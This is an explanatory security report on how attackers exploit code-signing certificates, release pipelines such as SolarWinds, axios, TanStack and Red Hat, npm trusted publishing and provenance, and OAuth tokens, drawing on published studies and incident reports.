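| Stolen key | CA's reason for revoking: key compromise | 21,991 | 284 |
| Stolen identity | CA's reason: privilege withdrawn; name found in the database | 3,070 | 193 |
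| Invented identity | CA's reason: privilege withdrawn; name not found | 1,480 | 125 |
| Recognised CA, route unknown | No usable reason | 1,887,730 | 22,650 |

The certificate column adds up to more than 43,286 because one certificate can appear under several types. Only the first two types produce an "unknown publisher" warning. Windows does not distinguish files of the other types from legitimate software.

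Zhao and colleagues labelled only 602 of the 23,252 certificates from recognised CAs, 284 of them as stolen, and left the other 97% unclassified. CAs had revoked just 3,309 of the certificates and given a specific reason for 598. The researchers extended the labels to other certificates with the same public key or holder's name, which produced 159 of the 284 stolen labels. They tested this step by hiding some known labels and predicting them from the rest. Every prediction was right, but the test can't detect errors in the CAs' stated reasons.

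The small sample is probably skewed too. In the 2017 data, CAs had revoked 15.3% of the compromised certificates, compared with 40.9% of certificates issued to identity thieves and 80% of those issued to shell companies. If CAs still hesitate to revoke a genuine publisher's certificate, a method that depends on revocations will miss a larger share of stolen keys than of fraudulent applications. The split between stolen and invented identities is also uncertain, because the database lacked about one in ten of the real companies that the researchers looked up by hand.

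With those limits, the labelled files suggest that malware signed with stolen keys goes undetected for longer. The average time from signing to first detection on VirusTotal was 66 days for stolen keys, 25 days for stolen identities and 39 days for invented ones. Zhao and colleagues give only averages, which a few very late detections can pull up, and VirusTotal cannot detect a file until someone submits it. Once found, stolen-key malware didn't look especially stealthy, as an average of 37 antivirus products flagged it, compared with 41 for stolen identities and 34 for invented ones.

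The real publisher's software may explain the delay by making the malware look legitimate. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, apparently because their owners hadn't noticed. Someone investigating a suspicious file would then find a working company with current, legitimate products signed with the same certificate. The study doesn't test whether this slowed detection.

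### Certificates issued to false names

To steal a key, thieves have to find a publisher with weak security, and certificate authorities now require publishers to keep their keys on hardware devices, which makes the keys harder to copy. Attackers can instead get a new certificate in a false name.

*Issued for Abuse* investigated the underground market for code-signing certificates in 2017 and found four main sellers, all claiming to get their stock directly from certificate authorities. Ordinary certificates mostly sold for $350 to $500. The researchers checked the stock count in one seller's web shop every five minutes and recorded 41 sales in 104 days, worth $16,150. Another seller charged $400 for a plain certificate and $800 for one that already had a good reputation with SmartScreen, so buyers paid as much for the reputation as for the verified name.

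*Issued for Abuse* concluded, partly from evidence in the malware itself, that buying certificates had overtaken theft by 2017. If thieves stole keys at random moments, first abuse should be spread fairly evenly over a certificate's life. But in the largest group of related malware, attackers had used about 60% of the abused certificates within a month of issue.

That finding also weakens the test that Kim and colleagues used. Sellers had begun signing harmless programs first to build a reputation, so a certificate found on both harmless and malicious files no longer clearly indicated theft. Zhao and colleagues' labels don't show which method is more common, since they cover 284 stolen certificates and 318 obtained under stolen or invented identities, out of a far larger number.

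Buyers and sellers also get several certificates out of one identity. Zhao and colleagues found applicants changing "LLC" in a company name to its Russian equivalent, replacing a capital I with a lowercase l, or inserting characters that look like ordinary spaces. In one case Sectigo, a large certificate authority (CA), revoked an attacker's first two certificates, then issued the same attacker 16 more under fake identities and eventually revoked only seven of those. The CA/Browser Forum's rules tell CAs to refuse new certificates to anyone known to have signed malware on purpose, but a CA can only do this if it recognises the applicant.

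By 2025 some criminals could get malware signed without holding a certificate themselves. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that ran a signing service from at least May 2025. Customers paid between $5,000 and $9,000 to upload malware and get it back with a valid signature, and those who paid more were served first. The group used Microsoft's own Artifact Signing, an online service that checks a developer's identity and issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed those checks with stolen identities from the United States and Canada.

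The customers included ransomware gangs. One of them, Vanilla Tempest, bought advertisements aimed at people searching for Microsoft Teams. The advertisements led to a fake installer that opened a backdoor on victims' computers, and in some cases the gang then deployed Rhysida ransomware.

Zhao and colleagues' data, which ends in 2024, showed an unusually low rate of abuse for Microsoft's certificates, and they thought this might mean that Microsoft was very good at preventing abuse. A group called Fox Tempest then created more than a thousand Microsoft certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the company sued the group in a New York federal court and seized its website in May 2026, and that the operators were already trying to move their customers to another code-signing service.

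The 72-hour limit leaves little time for anyone to steal and use the key, but if malware is signed and timestamped within those three days, its signature can stay valid long afterward. Microsoft therefore still had to revoke more than a thousand certificates one by one.

### Why the trust outlasts discovery

When a CA learns that a certificate has been abused, it publishes a revocation, either in a list of revoked certificates or through an online service that reports on one certificate at a time. The record includes a revocation date, from which signatures are no longer valid. This date may differ from the day the CA published the revocation.

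Suppose a CA issues a certificate on date tᵢ, it expires on tₑ, and the CA sets the revocation date to tᵣ. A file with a trusted timestamp t then has a valid signature if

tᵢ ≤ t ≤ tₑ and t < tᵣ

If the CA hasn't revoked the certificate, only the first condition applies. The rule doesn't depend on the current date, so a malicious file that passes now will still pass in ten years unless the CA revokes the certificate or changes tᵣ.

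In a hypothetical case, a CA issues a publisher a three-year certificate on 1 March 2022. A thief copies the publisher's key in spring 2023 and uses it to sign one piece of malware on 12 May and another on 3 October, while the publisher, unaware, keeps releasing software. An antivirus company finds the second piece on 9 December, and the CA publishes a revocation on 16 January 2024. The CA could backdate the revocation to 3 October 2023, to 12 May 2023, or to 1 March 2022, which would cancel the whole certificate.

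| File | Signed on | Date set too late (3 Oct 2023) | Date of first abuse (12 May 2023) | Whole certificate (1 Mar 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine version 1 | 10 Jun 2022 | valid | valid | invalid |
| Genuine version 2 | 15 Feb 2023 | valid | valid | invalid |
| Malware A | 12 May 2023 | **valid** | invalid | invalid |
| Genuine version 3 | 20 Sep 2023 | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Malware B | 3 Oct 2023 | invalid | invalid | invalid |
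| Genuine version 4 | 20 Nov 2023 | invalid | invalid | invalid |

With the October date, Malware A's signature stays valid indefinitely. The May date is the best of the three because it stops both pieces of malware and keeps two genuine releases valid, but the CA can choose it only if it knows about Malware A. If the CA suspects earlier abuse but doesn't know when it began, it must cancel the whole certificate to be sure of stopping all the malware, and the publisher must then re-sign all its software.

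In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) distinguish hard revocation, which cancels the whole certificate, from soft revocation, which cancels it from a later date. Of the 5,410 revoked certificates they examined, 82.8% had soft revocations. Zhao and colleagues found hard revocations on 69.5% of the 1,354 revoked certificates they could check. The two groups aren't comparable, because the first covers certificates revoked for any reason and the second only those that had signed malware, though CAs may also have become stricter. When a CA knows it issued a certificate to an impostor, there is no genuine software to protect, and CAs used hard revocation in over 96% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues labelled as stolen or invented identities.

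Of those 1,354 certificates, 322 (23.78%) had a revocation date later than the first known abuse, which left the signatures on 2,792 malware files valid. The 2017 study found almost the same rate, 7 of 27. *The Broken Shield* found a much lower rate, 45 of 891 soft-revoked certificates, but those weren't limited to certificates known to have signed malware. The largest error it found in a revocation date was 1,019 days.

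A CA can't set a revocation date until someone discovers the abuse. *Broken Shield* estimated how much goes undiscovered with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one sample contains n₁ certificates, a second contains n₂, and p appear in both, the total population is about n₁·n₂/p. With 100 in one sample, 200 in the other and 20 in both, the estimate would be 1,000. Using Symantec's and VirusTotal's data as the two samples, the researchers estimated that in a typical week of 2017 at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were signing malware, about 2.7 times as many as the two sources had seen between them. Security companies share malware samples, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the researchers treat it as a minimum.

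Certificate authorities (CAs) were slow to revoke abused certificates even after the abuse was discovered. Industry rules gave them seven days unless the owner had good reason for a delay. In one study of 254 certificates that had signed malware, CAs took an average of 171.4 days after the first detection to revoke them. The median was 38 days and the longest delay was 1,553 days. These figures count only certificates that a CA eventually revoked. Kim and colleagues had estimated in 2017 that about 80% of abused certificates were still unrevoked 5.6 years after the first malicious signature.

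Revocation looks no better in more recent data. In Zhao and colleagues' collection, 11,797 certificates from recognised CAs had signed malware, and the CAs had revoked 2,072 of them (17.56%), compared with 27 of 111 (24.3%) in 2017. The newer figure may be lower partly because the collection is much larger and includes obscure certificates that nobody reported. But 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files with these certificates still passed Microsoft's signature check when the researchers wrote.

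A correct and prompt revocation still has to reach the user's computer. Windows looks up revocations at an address written in the certificate, and *The Broken Shield* found that Windows usually treats the certificate as valid if it gets no answer. The researchers found 788 certificates with no such address and 13 revocation lists that were never available during the study. One list's domain had belonged to a reseller that had stopped selling certificates, and it was up for sale. When Windows does learn of a revocation, it treats the file as unsigned, which for an ordinary program means a warning that the user can dismiss.

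### Certificates that nobody can revoke

Zhao and colleagues identified another obstacle, which they call ghost certificates. CAs sign revocation lists to prevent forgery. By default, Windows expects a list to be signed by the intermediate certificate that issued the certificate being checked, but intermediate certificates expire. One major CA told the researchers that it couldn't revoke a certificate they had reported because the intermediate had expired. It didn't explain further, but its published policy follows a European standard under which CAs destroy the private keys of expired intermediates. Without that key, the CA can't sign a new revocation that Windows will accept. The malware's signature remains valid because it is timestamped.

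Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for ghost certificates. The intermediate certificate had expired in 3,545 cases, and 411 certificates came from CAs that had shut down, such as StartCom. Some fell into both groups. The researchers confirmed only some cases with the issuers and inferred most from records that CAs publish.

In one confirmed case from 2016, a certificate was used to sign more than 60 harmless files and then malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows now blocks that sample, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes its signature check. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft allow revocation records to be signed with a separate key, so that a CA could keep publishing them after an intermediate certificate expires. Without such a change, the number of ghost certificates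 will grow, because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

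## Hijacked release pipelines and genuine provenance records

The Induc virus gained valid signatures without anyone stealing a key. An attacker can achieve the same result with a chosen publisher by getting into its release pipeline, the automated system that builds a program from source code, tests it and publishes it. The publisher's own system then releases the malicious version, so every check on the publisher's identity passes without any forgery.

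### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020, the company sent customers Orion updates that contained a backdoor, later named SUNBURST. SecurityWeek reports that the United States and other governments blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service for the attack.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders worked in the company's build environment, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. They planted a tool there, which CrowdStrike, a security company that helped to investigate, analysed in *SUNSPOT*. The tool waited until a machine began to build Orion, then replaced one source file with a version that included the backdoor (The Hacker News, 2021). The intruders never altered the repository where developers store and review source code, so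 reviewing the code there would not have revealed the backdoor.

SolarWinds then signed the updates as it signed every other release. The intruders did not need to copy the signing key, because they had changed the program before signing. The signature was genuine, but SolarWinds never meant to release that code.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into a build. They shipped the backdoor in March 2020, and the public learned of it that December.

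Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach its operators. For the rest, the company relied on a sample of DNS data, records of the lookups that computers make to find an internet address, which showed very few servers in contact with the attackers. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021) gives a similar US government count of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attackers used the vendor's good name to get into thousands of networks, then chose a small fraction to spy on and forged sign-on tokens in some of those.

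Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the underlying problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He imagined changing a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form computers can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login command. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he proposed a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from tools they did not build themselves.

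SUNSPOT was cruder, since it ran alongside the compiler and did not copy itself, but it exploited the same gap between the code people can read and the program they run. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to tamper with all three in the same way.

### From stored tokens to named workflows

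npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, belongs to GitHub, the company that also hosts most open-source code. Maintainers, the people who run a project, often automate their releases with a GitHub workflow, a series of jobs defined by a file in the project's repository.

For years such a workflow had to log in to npm with a long-lived token that the maintainer stored in the project's settings. According to npm, these tokens can leak into public logs, need replacing by hand, often permit more than the job requires, and keep working for a thief until someone revokes them.

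Trusted publishing removes the stored token. It became generally available on npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), and PyPI, the main Python registry, offers it too. On npm it works like this:

1. The maintainer tells npm which workflow may publish the package, by entering the GitHub account, the repository and the workflow's filename. The maintainer may also name a GitHub environment, a setting that can place conditions on a job.
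2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of which job is running and where.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's entries and accepts the package if they match.

If the package and its repository are public, npm's publishing tool also creates a provenance attestation, a signed record of where the package came from. The job sends its OIDC token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which issues a certificate for that workflow and records the signature in a permanent public log. The attestation identifies the service that ran the build, the repository, the workflow, the commit (a saved state of the code) and the branch. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and most projects release from a protected one called main.

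Trusted publishing is meant to stop thieves from publishing with a stolen token, while provenance is meant to expose packages that didn't come from the project's own build system, such as an impostor's copy or a file swapped on its way to the registry. The maintainers of the axios library tell users that a successful provenance check proves where and from which commit the package was built, but not that the commit is free of bugs.

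npm doesn't insist on either measure. Unless the maintainer turns the older methods off, a package with a trusted publisher still accepts ordinary tokens and manual uploads. Until September 2026, each package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers had to find workarounds or keep a long-lived token for releases that it didn't cover.

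### axios: the maintainer's account

Programs use the npm package axios to send web requests. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, which stayed on npm for about three hours.

The attacker had spent about two weeks targeting the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes his post-mortem describing how it happened. Someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with what appeared to be staff profiles, and then to a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine and, in the post-mortem's words, "access to the npm account credentials".

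The first malicious version of axios, 1.14.1, had the same source code as 1.14.0. In *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) found only one meaningful change, an extra entry in the list of packages that axios needs. Axios never used the new package, which installed remote-control software on the computers of people who downloaded axios. Bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of that software limited the harm.

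npm's check of the account passed, but it did not cover whether Saayman was the person using the account or whether he wanted a release. The attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete users' reports of the compromise. A second maintainer saw what was happening but had fewer permissions, so he couldn't block the account and had to ask npm to remove the packages.

Many reports say that attackers used an old token to bypass trusted publishing. VentureBeat wrote that they published both versions with a stolen long-lived token despite the newer protections. *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, a post on a United Nations University site, gives a more detailed account that draws on the security company Huntress. It says that the workflow for axios's 1.x releases supplied a stored token alongside the OIDC token, and that npm uses the stored token when it receives both, so the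 stored token rather than the OIDC token had authenticated every one of those releases.

The primary sources don't support that explanation. npm says its tool tries OIDC first and uses a stored token only if that fails. The registry record for version 1.14.0, the last genuine release, lists GitHub Actions as the publisher and includes a trusted publisher entry, so that release did not rely on a stored token. The record for 1.14.1 lists Saayman's account instead, which Tafani-Dereeper reads as a release straight from the account. But npm tokens also belong to user accounts, so a stolen token could have produced the same record. Saayman confirmed that the older 0.x releases still depended on a long-lived token, which he revoked, but his post-mortem mentions only account credentials.

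The attacker may therefore have used an old token, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it. Either way, the attacker avoided trusted publishing, because npm also accepted direct publishing from the account. Turning off tokens might not have helped, since the attacker got past the account's two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Saayman wondered whether the attacker had used a recovery code.

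The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland used the axios attack to make a fair criticism of trusted publishing, which checks who published a package but not whether they meant to. Axios is a poor example, though, because its malicious versions never went through trusted publishing, whereas those in the next two attacks did.

### TanStack: a stranger's code in the release job

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the genuine trusted publisher authenticated every version and that nobody had altered the release workflow. No maintainer had lost a password or token.

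The attacker began as an outsider. Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and propose the changes to the project's maintainers as a pull request. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that one of the project's workflows built the code in each pull request to measure how it would affect the size of the software. GitHub normally holds such jobs for first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them, but this type of workflow ran without approval.

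The workflow's author had recognised the danger and limited the job's permissions, but the limits did not apply to the cache, which stores downloaded files so that one job can reuse what another has fetched. The attacker's code left altered files in the cache. The attacker then changed the proposal so that it appeared empty, and closed it.

Nearly eight hours later a maintainer approved two unrelated changes. Each approval started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache, so the attacker's code ran inside the genuine release job. The code broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, as intended. But the job had permission to request an OIDC token. The attacker's code took one from the running job's memory and used it to publish the packages directly to npm. npm had assured maintainers that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

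npm's check established that the token came from TanStack's release workflow on the main branch. It did not cover which code within that job was asking to publish. The attestations had the same gap. They accurately recorded TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch, and nothing in them distinguished the malicious packages from real releases. The only false identity in the whole episode was the author's name on the attacker's commit, which claimed to be Anthropic's AI model Claude, and GitHub lets people write anything in that field.

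An outside researcher reported the packages within about half an hour. TanStack had no monitoring that would have detected them, and it couldn't remove most of them because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. npm's staff had to remove them, which took hours.

By then the malware was spreading. It collected passwords, keys and tokens from each computer that installed it, looked up which other packages the victim maintained, and republished those with the same malware inside. Each victim's reputation therefore helped to deceive the next users. According to the SLSA project, which publishes a security standard for software builds, the attack reached more than 170 packages, including some in the namespaces of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. The *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* from Grafana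 Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes how the attack reached the company the same day.

### Red Hat: a release from a throwaway branch

On 1 June 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 packages in the npm namespace that the software company Red Hat uses for its cloud services. Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026) notes that developers widely trust this namespace because only official Red Hat packages can appear in it.

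Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account that pushed unauthorised commits to the company's repositories. How the attacker got control of the account is unknown. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* quotes the security company Wiz, which found that the commits bypassed code review.

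Changes to the main branch required a reviewed pull request, and the attacker never touched it. According to the reconstruction in BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), the attacker instead used the compromised account to create new branches, each containing a fake release workflow with the same filename as the real one. Creating a branch started the workflow, which requested an OIDC token from GitHub and published the packages. The attacker then deleted the branch. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered had lasted between 1 and 73 seconds.

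npm accepted the packages because the account, repository and filename matched. It did not check the branch, or whether the contents of the workflow file were the ones that Red Hat's staff had reviewed. A maintainer can restrict publishing to certain branches through a GitHub environment, but this is optional. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat hadn't done so, since publishing from arbitrary branches worked, but it couldn't see the settings.

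Trusted publishing had removed the stored npm token, but anyone who could write to the repository could now publish the package. The researcher Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that the feature "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, GitHub's own long-lived credentials. Trusted publishing still helps, because a thief who has only an old npm token from a project's logs can't use it to publish, and an attack through GitHub leaves more evidence. But the GitHub credentials that now allow publishing are not much harder to steal than the npm token was.

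Red Hat reported little harm to its own customers. The packages are parts of the web interface for its cloud console. The company released no version of the console during the attack, and its process strips out the kind of installation script the malware relied on. Outside developers who installed the packages directly did not have that protection. The attacker kept using the account for about nine and a half hours, and late in the day also planted files on ordinary working branches, set to run when a developer opened the code in an editor or an AI coding agent.

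### The dispute over build levels

TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations, and many commentators concluded that provenance had failed. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reported that the packages had passed SLSA provenance checks and looked legitimate to every tool that verified their origin. Several reports went further and said that the attestations met SLSA Build Level 3, the standard's highest build level.

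The SLSA project disputes that. The attestations were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, where a hosted service runs the build and signs a record of it. This is enough to catch an impostor who uploads a package under a similar name, because they cannot produce a record that leads back to the real repository.

Level 3 adds isolation. The service must ensure that a build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, change the environment of a later build, or reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs the provenance. TanStack's attacker did all three, so the project says that a service meeting Level 3 would have blocked this attack.

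The reports that Level 3 had failed were mistaken, almost by definition, because Level 3 prohibits the cache tampering that began the attack. But a person who checks a package learns only that it has a valid attestation and which service built it, and has to find out separately how well that service isolates its builds. Ordinary developers will probably make the same mistake that security journalists did.

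Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also takes extra work, because a project must hand its build to a shared workflow that somebody else maintains instead of writing its own. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow rather than removing it. Users still face Thompson's problem, since they have to rely on a builder whose work they haven't inspected, but a project with a few well-guarded builders has fewer places to defend.

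GitHub has since closed much of the route used to attack TanStack for all its users. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with other workflows, and made its standard tool for fetching code block outsiders' code in the commonly exploited situations unless the maintainer opts out.

Isolation answers only some of the attacks, however. The table applies it to all four.

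| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Would Level 3 isolation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The company's build machines | Only if the build service had been out of the intruders' reach |
| axios | The maintainer's npm account | No, because the packages never went through the project's build |
| TanStack | Files in a cache shared between jobs | Yes |
| Red Hat | A maintainer's GitHub account | No, because an isolated service would have faithfully run the fake workflow |

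The SLSA project acknowledges that provenance records which builder ran, from which source and with which settings, but cannot establish that the code was what the producer intended. If an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the attestation will reveal it, because the attestation is accurate. The project suggests adding other evidence, including its newer Source Track, which records whether a change went through the required review before it entered the repository. A user who required such a record could have rejected Red Hat's malicious packages. TanStack's would have been harder to reject, because those releases were built from ordinary commits that a maintainer had approved.

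### Evidence that nobody checked

Public records contained a warning sign in each of the three npm attacks, but people could have acted on some of these signs earlier than on others.

The warning sign for axios was a change of publisher. Version 1.14.0 had come from GitHub Actions, but 1.14.1 came from a personal account whose contact address had changed to one the attacker controlled. npm had both facts when it received the package. A rule that held back any version with weaker evidence of origin than the previous one would have caught 1.14.1. It would probably have missed the second malicious version, 0.30.4, because the 0.x releases had not moved to trusted publishing, so a release from a personal account would have looked normal. npm has since introduced a restriction, effective June 2026, that makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or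 uses a recovery code.

Red Hat's attestations contained the names of the throwaway branches. The attestation for a package called types recorded a branch named oidc-61fff775 that had existed for about a second. That attestation is still in Sigstore's public log, although npm has deleted the package. A registry or user could have compared the branch with the one Red Hat normally released from and rejected the package immediately. BoostSecurity points out that users typically check only whether a package has provenance from the expected repository, and compares this to the common misreading of the browser padlock.

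The same test would not have helped with TanStack, whose attestations correctly recorded the main branch. The warning sign was that packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded. According to SLSA, monitoring for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

That would have been too late to stop the first batch. TanStack's timeline shows that npm received the first packages at 19:20:39 and that the run finished and was recorded as failed eight seconds later. The second batch arrived at 19:26:14. An automatic response to the first failure would have had about five and a half minutes to block the second batch, and could have warned users long before npm removed the packages.

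The failure was also partly luck. TanStack's maintainers note that the attacker happened to use code that broke the tests. If the tests had passed, both runs could have ended normally, and the malicious packages would have come from the right repository, workflow and branch, with a successful build.

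## Stolen and forged access tokens

The TanStack attacker copied an OIDC token from a running job, and npm accepted it from code the project had never approved. Much ordinary business software relies on tokens that work the same way. A company's chat tool, calendar and backup service may each hold a token that gives access to the company's email or customer records, and a thief who copies the token gets the same access.

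### How an application gets its tokens

Suppose a sales manager wants a chat tool to save its conversations in the company's customer database. The two services use OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one application act on an account held at another service without sharing the password. The steps are:

1. The chat tool sends the manager's browser to the database service, along with the chat tool's name and its scope, the list of actions it wants to perform.
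2. The manager signs in to the database service with a password and a second factor, such as a hardware key. The chat tool sees neither.
3. The service shows a consent screen with the tool's name and scope, and the manager approves.
4. The service issues two tokens to the chat tool. The tool attaches the access token, which usually expires within hours, to every request. The refresh token lasts much longer, and its only use is to get new access tokens.
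5. When the access token expires, the chat tool sends the refresh token and gets another. The manager takes no part in this and may have gone home.

This is much better than giving the chat tool a password, which would open the whole account. The manager can also cancel one tool's access without affecting any other tool's.

The second factor matters only in step 2. After that, the service treats the tokens as proof that a strong login took place. Most are bearer tokens, so they work for anyone who presents them. A thief who copies the refresh token in August benefits from the login that the manager completed with a hardware key in March. Some services also require the application's secret before they renew a token, but a thief who has broken into the application's servers may find that secret there too.

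The session tokens that keep people logged in to websites have the same weakness. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises research by the security company Huntress on attackers who collected such tokens from Microsoft 365 users between mid-July and late September 2026. In one method, the attackers put a relay between the victim and the real login page. The victim completed a genuine login, including the second factor, and the relay kept the resulting token. The attackers then replayed the tokens from rented servers, sometimes within minutes. About one attempt in 400 succeeded, which got them into 97 accounts at 79 organisations.

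The attackers used these sessions to get longer-lasting credentials. They registered at least 48 devices of their own with the victims' organisations, and in several cases replaced the victim's second factor with one they controlled. Resetting the victim's password does not undo either change.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for all of them.

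Salesloft, which hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, reported that the intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens, without having to deceive any of those companies.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. The queries Google published start by counting the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system, then request details of active users and up to 10,000 support cases.

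Support cases can contain secrets because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in passwords or configuration files. Google concluded that the intruder's main aim was to collect credentials. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Each could give access to a system that had no connection to Drift.

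On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This cut off the intruder's access, but it did not disable any Amazon keys that customers had pasted into support cases. Google therefore told affected companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

At first, Salesloft said that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens gave the intruder access only to mail accounts connected to Drift, not to a company's other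 accounts.

Google later said that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (Foulger, 2026, *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*). Fewer may have lost sensitive data.

### What the logs showed

The requests looked legitimate to Salesforce. They carried valid tokens for an application that each customer had approved, used Salesforce's normal programming interface, and were for records that Drift had permission to read. Foulger, of the security company Darktrace, notes that firewalls and security software on employees' computers didn't help. The intruder connected straight to Salesforce, so the traffic never passed through the customer's network.

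But the requests differed from Drift's usual traffic in ways the token check didn't cover. Of the 20 internet addresses that Google linked to the intruder, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A chat company's servers have no obvious reason to use it. Requests also carry a label identifying the software that sent them. Two of the four labels Google listed were for common Python tools that many legitimate scripts use. Another was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which should have looked odd next to Drift's name.

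Darktrace saw the pattern at two American customers. On 17 August an account at one of them logged in through Drift from an unfamiliar address while its user was active somewhere else, then made many requests and deleted a job. The same thing happened at the other customer the next day, finishing within a minute of the login. Darktrace's software recommended disabling the account, but the customer had set it to require human approval. The intruder removed some traces by deleting its query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained intact.

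These signs are easier to see afterwards than at the time. Foulger doesn't report how often the same rules raise false alarms, and people log in from unfamiliar addresses for innocent reasons. An unfamiliar address is stronger evidence of misuse for an integration such as Drift, because a server program connects from far fewer places than a travelling employee does.

### Approving the wrong application

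In consent phishing, an attacker persuades users to approve an application he controls, which gets him access tokens without stealing them. The user signs in to the real service with a real second factor, and the service issues tokens to the attacker's application as it would to any other.

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving invitations to open a shared document, often from people they knew. The link led to Google's genuine sign-in page, which asked them to let an application called "Google Docs" read, send and delete their email and manage their contacts. Someone outside Google had registered the application under that name, and Google's system had allowed it. Once a user approved, the application sent the same invitation to that person's contacts.

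Google stopped the attack in about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Since Gmail had more than a billion users, that could mean up to a million people. According to Google, the attacker had obtained contact information but no other data.

The usual advice to check a page's address before typing a password would not have helped, because the address was Google's. Each invitation also came from a real account, so recipients had the same reason to trust it as victims of lateral phishing. Only the application's name was false, and users had to rely on Google to check it. Google later tightened its checks on new applications.

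Attackers can also exploit users' trust in a platform. Techzine's *How attackers use Microsoft agents to steal OAuth tokens* describes a technique that the security company Datadog named CoPhish. CoPhish uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, in which anyone with a licence or a free trial can create an agent and customise its login step. Users have trouble recognising the link as phishing because it leads to a legitimate Microsoft site.

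### Secrets that belong to an application

OAuth also lets an application sign in as itself, without acting for any user. For example, a program that backs up files at night presents its own secret and receives an access token with permissions that an administrator approved earlier. No person is present to provide a second factor.

Developers sometimes leave such secrets in code they publish. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports that public repositories contained more than half a million credentials of various kinds that still worked. Roughly 200,000 of them were exposed after GitHub turned on by default a feature meant to stop people from uploading secrets.

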